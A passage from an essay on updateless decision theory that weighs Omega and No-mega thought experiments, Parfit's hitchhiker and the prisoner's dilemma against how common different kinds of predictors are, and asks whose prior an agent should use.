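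Norton concludes that equal probabilities are appropriate only if we already know enough to identify the right way to divide the possibilities. He thinks no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. A completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in "France" as in "France or Ireland", but "France or Ireland" must have the higher probability unless Ireland's is zero. Someone completely ignorant about predictors couldn't calculate an expected value for either policy, so she couldn't use her ignorance to show that No-mega and Yes-mega cancel.

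Greaves accepts that the unrestricted rule of equal odds leads to contradictions, but thinks some restricted version must be right. Medical researchers rely on something similar when they begin a trial with a prior that favors no result. She admits that nobody knows how to state the restriction in general and relies on intuition to identify the clear cases.

No-mega and Yes-mega are a clear case of simple cluelessness only while we know nothing about why such beings would exist. One being might reward payers because it wants people to honor bargains they would have agreed to in advance. Another might reward refusers because it wants to discourage strangers from asking for money with clever stories. These are different kinds of reasons, much like the arguments about population. An agent who takes them into account faces complex cluelessness and can no longer use the symmetry between "pay"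 and "refuse" to set her weights.

The commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* disagreed about a similar asymmetry. One argued that giving the mugger five dollars was as likely to kill people as to save them, so the possibilities cancelled. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third pointed out that the mugger either has opened with an outrageous lie or isn't an ordinary person, in which case what we know about people may not apply. They could argue about this because the mugger had made a threat, whereas a No-mega or Yes-mega that we merely imagine has given us nothing comparable to assess.

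Greaves explores the idea that in complex cases an agent should have a set of probability functions instead of just one. Under the most permissive rule she considers, an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set. Suppose an agent thinks that No-mega would pay $10,000 and that its description could be anything from ten bits shorter than Omega's to a hundred bits longer. Paying is better if No-mega's description is longer by more than 1.01 bits, and refusing is better below that threshold, so this rule permits both. To show that the agent must pay, UDT's defenders would have to rule out every difference below 1.01 bits.

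## Which predictors are common, and what evidence the prior may use

An agent who can't tell which predictors have shorter descriptions could ask which ones she is more likely to meet. People constantly predict one another, usually for a reason. Lenders want to know whether borrowers will repay, and employers whether applicants will slack off. Both reward people they expect to be reliable. A lender has little apparent reason to lend only to people who won't repay, so predictors who reward reliability are probably far more common than predictors who punish it.

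### Parfit's hitchhiker

The usual example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version in *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, you are dying of thirst in a desert when a driver offers to take you to the nearest town if you will pay for the detour. You have no money on you, but you could withdraw some in town. The driver takes only people he thinks will pay.

Once in town, an FDT agent pays. CDT and EDT agents refuse because they are already safe and paying would only cost them money, the same reasoning as in counterfactual mugging. A driver who foresees this leaves them in the desert. A UDT agent pays if her prior makes drivers like this one common enough.

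The anti-predictor here would be a contrary driver, who rescues only people he expects not to pay. He would make every detour at his own expense and turn away every paying passenger. He might do this once out of spite or curiosity, but if he drove for a living he would soon go out of business. Even people who reward broken promises usually want some reliability. A thief may want a guard who will betray his employer, but the thief also needs the guard to do what he was bribed to do.

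Drnickbone ended his post on timeless decision theory (TDT) by asking whether beings like Omega are more likely to present agents with Newcomb's problem, where TDT does well, or with problems built to defeat it. Considering why anyone would make predictions suggests that Newcomb's problem is more likely. Someone who wants to know how a person will behave has a reason to study that person. In drnickbone's problems, Omega simulates a TDT agent no matter who is playing. Few predictors would have a use for that, since they would learn nothing about anyone else.

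But Newcomb's predictor has no obvious purpose either, since it gives away a million dollars and gets nothing back. Nor does Omega in counterfactual mugging, which loses an average of $4,950 to each person who would pay. Lenders and drivers are therefore good evidence that agents benefit from keeping bargains nobody can enforce, but only indirect evidence about one-boxing.

A more realistic case resembles counterfactual mugging. Two neighbouring farmers might help each other after a bad harvest, but each helps only if he expects that the other would have helped him. Like Omega, each farmer rewards his neighbour for what that neighbour would do in different circumstances. Both gain, because help is worth most to a farmer who has just lost a crop. A farmer who helped only neighbours who would never help him would get nothing in return.

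CDT agents would keep many of these bargains too, because neighbours meet again and lenders can sue. To compare the theories, we should count only bargains in which nobody can punish a defaulter afterwards. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* claims that commitments of this sort are "extremely common in real life" and gives hiring as an example. A commenter objected that people cannot really commit themselves, because someone who resolves to wash the dishes tomorrow must still decide then whether to do it. This is a fair point about what people can do, but employers reward what they expect an applicant to do, whether or not she has committed to it. A better reason for doubt is that most employees can be fired, so a CDT agent would usually work hard too.

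### A model of encounters

We can compare being disposed to pay with being disposed to refuse by adding up what each disposition earns over a lifetime. For each kind of predictor, let n be the average number of times a person meets it, and let g be how much more a payer gets from each meeting than a refuser. The payer's total advantage is

A = Σ n × g.

The gain g is positive for predictors who reward payers and negative for those who punish them. Suppose there is one kind of each. Payers gain G from each rewarder and lose L to each punisher, so they come out ahead if

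(meetings with rewarders) / (meetings with punishers) > L / G.

Suppose a rescue from the desert is worth $1,000,000 and the fare is $1,000. A payer then does $999,000 better than a refuser with an ordinary driver and $1,000,000 worse with a contrary one. Paying is better on average if ordinary drivers are more than about 1.001 times as common as contrary ones, so the frequency argument works here without a precise estimate, as long as ordinary drivers are more common.

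Swindlers make the calculation less favourable. A swindler looks for people who honour informal debts and asks them to pay for a benefit he never provided. With some invented rates, the totals might look like this:

| Kind of predictor | Meetings per lifetime | Payer's gain per meeting | Effect on payer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver | 1 in 1,000 | $999,000 | +$999 |
| Contrary driver | 1 in 1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$1 |
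| Swindler | 1 in 2 | −$1,000 | −$500 |
| Total | | | +$498 |

If payers met swindlers twice as often, or about once in a lifetime, their advantage would disappear. Meeting one ordinary driver makes up for the losses to 999 swindlers, but few people are ever stranded in a desert, while almost anyone can receive a fraudulent bill.

Swindlers are a serious counterexample because they have an excellent reason to predict who will pay. The frequency argument is right that few people gain by punishing reliability for its own sake, but many gain by exploiting it. Swindlers also seek out their victims, so someone who pays meets more of them than someone who refuses. Blackmailers likewise look for people who give in.

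The hitchhiker could avoid most swindlers by paying only for benefits she has received, since she can see that she is in town. This policy doesn't help someone who meets Omega, because on tails she has received nothing and cannot check what would have happened on heads. Nesov stipulates that she knows Omega is honest, but outside his story a swindler could make the same claim. The possibility of swindlers is therefore a stronger reason to refuse Omega than to refuse the driver.

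Communities can also penalize people for holding a theory. Suppose one FDT follower in a hundred lives among neighbours who would shun her for it, costing her $100,000. The average cost per follower is then $1,000, which is more than the $498 advantage in the table. But someone who pays drivers out of honesty keeps the $498 and avoids the penalty. An FDT follower with such neighbours therefore has a reason not to follow the theory, or at least not to say so, but no reason to stop paying drivers.

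A commenter on drnickbone's post suspected that discrimination by theory would be popular if people really used decision theories. One reason is that a person's theory is a clue to her behaviour. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that people constantly leak information about the rules they follow, sometimes in blog posts. A driver who has read a hitchhiker's defence of CDT might leave her behind because he expects her not to pay. This kind of discrimination favours FDT, so communities that discriminate by theory could either help or hurt FDT.

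The gains can also depend on how many agents share a disposition. Wei Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists such a case among the problems he could not solve. Most agents in a population follow UDT or TDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. They meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Suppose each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

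Let x be the share of UDT agents in the population, and assume they all make the same choice. They average 3x dollars if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, so they cooperate when x is above one third. A CDT agent always defects, and averages 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x dollars when the UDT agents cooperate. If 90% of the population follows UDT, a UDT agent averages $2.70 and a CDT agent averages $4.60.

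The CDT agent does well here because cooperators are common. If everyone followed her example, everyone would get $1. We can't tell which disposition earns the most by counting how often cooperation is rewarded, because the exceptions may earn more than the majority.

### How many predictors know more than the agent

Rates matter in Newcomb's problem even without an anti-predictor. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, considers a predictor that works from data. The predictor calculates a probability ω that the agent will one-box, then fills the opaque box with probability ω. The agent is unsure what she will do and assigns probability p to one-boxing. She believes the predictor started from the same prior as she did and has all her data, and perhaps more. She doesn't know ω, and σ² is the variance of her estimate of it.

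If she learned that she was going to one-box, her probability that the box is full would rise from p to p + σ²/p. If she learned that she was going to two-box, it would fall to p − σ²/(1 − p). The difference between these is σ²/(p(1 − p)). With R dollars at stake in the opaque box and r dollars in the transparent one, one-boxing has the higher expected reward if

r/R ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p)).

If the predictor learns nothing about her choice from its extra data, σ² is zero and she should two-box. If it can infer her choice with certainty from those data, the right-hand side is 1 and she should one-box. The comparison uses ordinary conditional probabilities, as EDT does, so it wouldn't persuade a CDT agent.

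Suppose a share s of predictors know exactly what she will do, and the rest know no more than she does. Then σ² is s × p(1 − p), and the condition becomes s ≥ r/R. With $1,000 and $1,000,000 in the boxes, she should one-box if at least one predictor in a thousand knows her choice.

That is a low threshold, but she can't see what data the predictor has, so she needs a prior over it. If she isn't sure the predictor shares her prior, Hoang adds, she also needs a prior over the predictor's possible priors. Hoang conjectures, but has not proved, that one-boxing would still be better if the predictor were sufficiently well informed.

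### Whose prior counts

UDT evaluates policies using the agent's prior beliefs. These could be the beliefs she would have before seeing any evidence, those she has when she adopts her policy, or those of whoever designed her.

Which evidence the prior may use matters for the frequency argument because frequencies are evidence. An agent who has counted a thousand ordinary drivers and no contrary ones can use that count only if her prior may include it, and a prior from before all evidence does not.

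However, every piece of evidence that she lets into her prior makes her miss some bargains. Suppose her earliest prior gives equal probability to a world of ordinary drivers and a world of contrary ones. She grows up and finds that the drivers are ordinary. An honest predictor then asks her for $100, and says that in the other world it would have given her $10,000 if it had predicted that she would pay in this one. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 by her earliest prior but −$100 by her present beliefs. The kind of driver she finds plays the same role as the coin in counterfactual mugging, and an agent who has included that evidence in her prior will refuse to pay.

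The three choices compare as follows:

| Whose beliefs | Frequencies they include | Bargains the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's, before all evidence | None that anyone has observed | None |
| The agent's, when she adopts her policy | Whatever she has observed by then | Those that depend on anything she has learned by then |
| The designer's, when building the agent | Whatever the designer has observed | Those that depend on anything the designer had learned |

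An agent could also let her prior use some kinds of evidence and not others. She might include the frequency of drivers but not the result of a coin toss, or the reverse, and neither choice is simply more updateless.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the beliefs the hitchhiker held in the desert work well as a prior. When the driver was assessing her, she already knew how common different kinds of drivers are, but not that she would be rescued. By those beliefs, paying is the better policy. Using earlier beliefs doesn't help in Nesov's story, where the agent learns about the game and the coin toss at the same time.

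Kosoy's answer to the anti-Newcomb problem relied on the beliefs of the agent's designer, whom she calls its precursor. A designer knows much about the world but not how later coins will land, so the designer's beliefs could include how common different predictors are and still support later bargains. But in *Identity and quining in UDT* Kosoy calls it unrealistic for a programmer to write a formal model of herself into an AI. She suggests replacing the programmer with an average over all theories of physics that contain the AI's hardware, weighted by a Solomonoff prior. This average would seem to discard most of what a real programmer knows about predictors, and it again requires choosing a reference machine.

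Taking the designer's position can also change how an agent acts toward similar agents. In the comments on *Identity and quining in UDT*, Dai described an AI built by humans that meets one built by aliens in space. Each side can build weapons or not, with payoffs like the prisoner's dilemma. Two UDT agents might cooperate, but the humans who build the AI are not UDT agents, and they might do better with an AI that defects. Dai concluded, and Kosoy agreed, that under Kosoy's theory the AI's choice would depend on how closely it thinks the human and alien designers' decisions are correlated.

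Humans have no designer whose beliefs they could use. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers evolution as a substitute, since it has presumably built some useful information into our genes. But he argues that we can trust this information only as far as evolution resembles a process that starts from a prior and updates it. We would then have to ask what prior evolution started with.

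### Weights as a measure of caring

Dai considers three ways to interpret the weights a prior gives to possible worlds. They might be beliefs about which world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in, or degrees to which different worlds are real. He finds all three arbitrary. A prior held before any evidence should represent total ignorance, but any definite prior contains information, such as the choice of reference machine.

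He therefore leans towards a fourth interpretation, in which all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each one. The weights are just as arbitrary under this interpretation, but people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He admits that it may only add another hard problem about values.

On this interpretation, an agent who pays Omega on tails knows how the coin landed but still cares about the world where it landed heads. It also changes the dispute over No-mega, because two agents who give different weights to Omega's worlds and No-mega's worlds might agree on every fact and differ only in what they care about. In that case, no evidence could show that either was wrong.

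A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* objected that we could then choose whatever weights we found pleasant. Someone could care only about worlds where everything turns out as he wishes, or where people get what they want by covering themselves in red body paint. The reply was that we would have to choose the weights through moral philosophy, as we already do with utilities, and that people are not free to change what they care about for convenience. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would probably not put all his money into lottery tickets, which suggests that he already cares more about simple worlds.

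I think this reply shows that most people don't have wishful weights, but not that there would be anything wrong with having them. It also doesn't help with Omega and No-mega, because people's ordinary behaviour reveals very little about how much they care about worlds containing either one.

The frequency argument can still help here. An agent can decide how much to care about a world, but not how many contrary drivers it contains. If she cares mostly about worlds where people trade and have to judge whom to trust, she cares mostly about worlds where ordinary drivers outnumber contrary ones, and she can work this out without having met any drivers.

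*What does probability really mean*, a later forum post, describes the caring interpretation as popular but expresses reservations about it. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai also questioned whether UDT is right to treat different ways of reasoning about which observer one is as different preferences, and asked where such preferences are supposed to come from.

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi (2026) thinks weights can't be purely a matter of taste. A friend who says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room seems wrong in some important sense. But he knows of no formal prior that explains why, since some reference machine has Bigfoot built into it. For ordinary questions, such as whether it will rain, he defines a probability by the odds at which he would bet.

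For stranger questions, Matolcsi prefers to ask what to do instead of asking for a probability. One of his reasons complicates any count of predictors. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that an advanced civilization spends a billionth of its resources on simulating people who seem to live in our period of history. He argues that simulated people like us would then vastly outnumber real ones. Most predictors that simulated people meet might be simulators, and we can infer little about simulators' motives from those of drivers and lenders. Matolcsi mostly acts as if he were outside any simulation. An agent who did the same could go back to counting ordinary predictors, but this would not be evidence that simulators are rare among predictors.

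### How much evidence to let in

Martín Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn’t solve most problems* that an agent has no neutral way to choose which information her actions should depend on. In the comments, Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information, since an updateless agent can learn anything she likes and respond as her past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but answered that she still has to decide which information to act on. Letting an action depend on what she learns helps her adapt, but it may also let others exploit her. Agents with different priors will make this tradeoff differently, and no rule independent of their beliefs can settle it.

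One commenter proposed that agents update on the results of calculations but not on observations, a rule that any agent could use. It would allow only part of the frequency argument. An agent could still reason that contrary drivers have no motive and would go out of business, because she can work that out by thinking, but she couldn't use a count of the drivers she had seen.

Soto doubts that anyone can sharply separate calculation from observation, and worries that other agents would not follow the same limit and might gain by ignoring it. The commenter accepted that the rule gives up some value but was "horrified by the mess" that comes from trying to be updateless about logic. Dai similarly admitted in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that it isn't clear how to make the most obvious version of that idea work, and that he is not sure UDT is on the right track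 at all.

An agent may also learn of a possibility she had never considered, which is different from getting evidence about one she had. *Open-minded updatelessness* examines this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. One driver, Alice, faces a predictor. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice never will, and otherwise keeps going. A "crazy" predictor keeps going whatever she would do.

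Suppose that winning is worth $100 to Alice, swerving is worth nothing and a crash costs her $900. Let c be her prior probability that the predictor is crazy. A policy of never swerving is worth

100 × (1 − c) − 900 × c = 100 − 1,000c,

while a policy of swerving whenever the predictor keeps going is worth nothing. She should therefore swerve if c is above 10%.

Now suppose that crazy predictors have never occurred to her, so she has decided never to swerve. She thinks of them only after the predictor keeps going. A closed-minded agent sticks to her plan. An open-minded agent asks what weight she should have given crazy predictors at the start, had she been aware of them, without counting the predictor's behaviour as evidence that it is crazy. If she settles on 20%, she swerves and gets $0. Never swerving would have an expected value of −$100 under the same prior.

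A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If it keeps going, it makes her think of crazy predictors, and she swerves. *Open-minded updatelessness* accepts this drawback because a policy that ignores a real danger is worse by Alice's revised prior.

The same approach would apply to an agent who decides to pay Omega and later reads about No-mega. She has to decide what weight No-mega should have had all along, and can't dismiss it just because it is new to her. For crazy predictors, *Open-minded updatelessness* suggests thinking about the evolutionary processes that shape how opponents reason and which strategies those processes would produce. This is the frequency argument again, without a count of actual opponents. It should keep the weight of contrary drivers low, but it applies less to No-mega, which doesn't need to earn a living or compete with anyone.

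### What repeated encounters can settle

An agent who can use her observations may need very few of them. Suppose she starts by treating every mix of ordinary and contrary drivers as equally likely. After observing k ordinary drivers and no contrary ones, she should consider the next driver k + 1 times as likely to be ordinary as contrary. In the desert, payers do better if this ratio is above 1.001, so observing one ordinary driver is enough. If a contrary being could cost a payer $1 billion, she would need to observe about 1,000 ordinary drivers. Experience therefore rules out common punishers much more easily than rare ones with enormous stakes.

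Her own rescues are also a biased sample of drivers, because a payer whom a contrary driver leaves in the desert doesn't live to report it. Even if half of all drivers were contrary, surviving payers would remember only ordinary drivers, and surviving refusers would remember only contrary ones. To estimate the true proportions, she would need to know about the people who died or see how drivers treat passengers with different dispositions.

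Some predictors leave no trace. A being that secretly pays people who would refuse Omega might already have paid her through an unexplained bank error, and she could not know why. If Omega played its game with her many times, using a new coin each time, she would at least see whether it paid on heads. But if it based later predictions on her choices in earlier rounds, a CDT agent would also have a reason to pay, and the theories would no longer disagree about what to do.

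In *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, part of a forum discussion of updatelessness, one participant considers the reply that a good prior would already allow for everything the agent might later discover. He answers that a prior has to end somewhere, and ends long before the agent knows enough to commit herself forever.

A UDT agent can use her experience too, since she can adopt a policy of paying if she has seen a thousand ordinary drivers. But her experience doesn't reduce the weight she gives to beings in other worlds, such as Demski's lizards.
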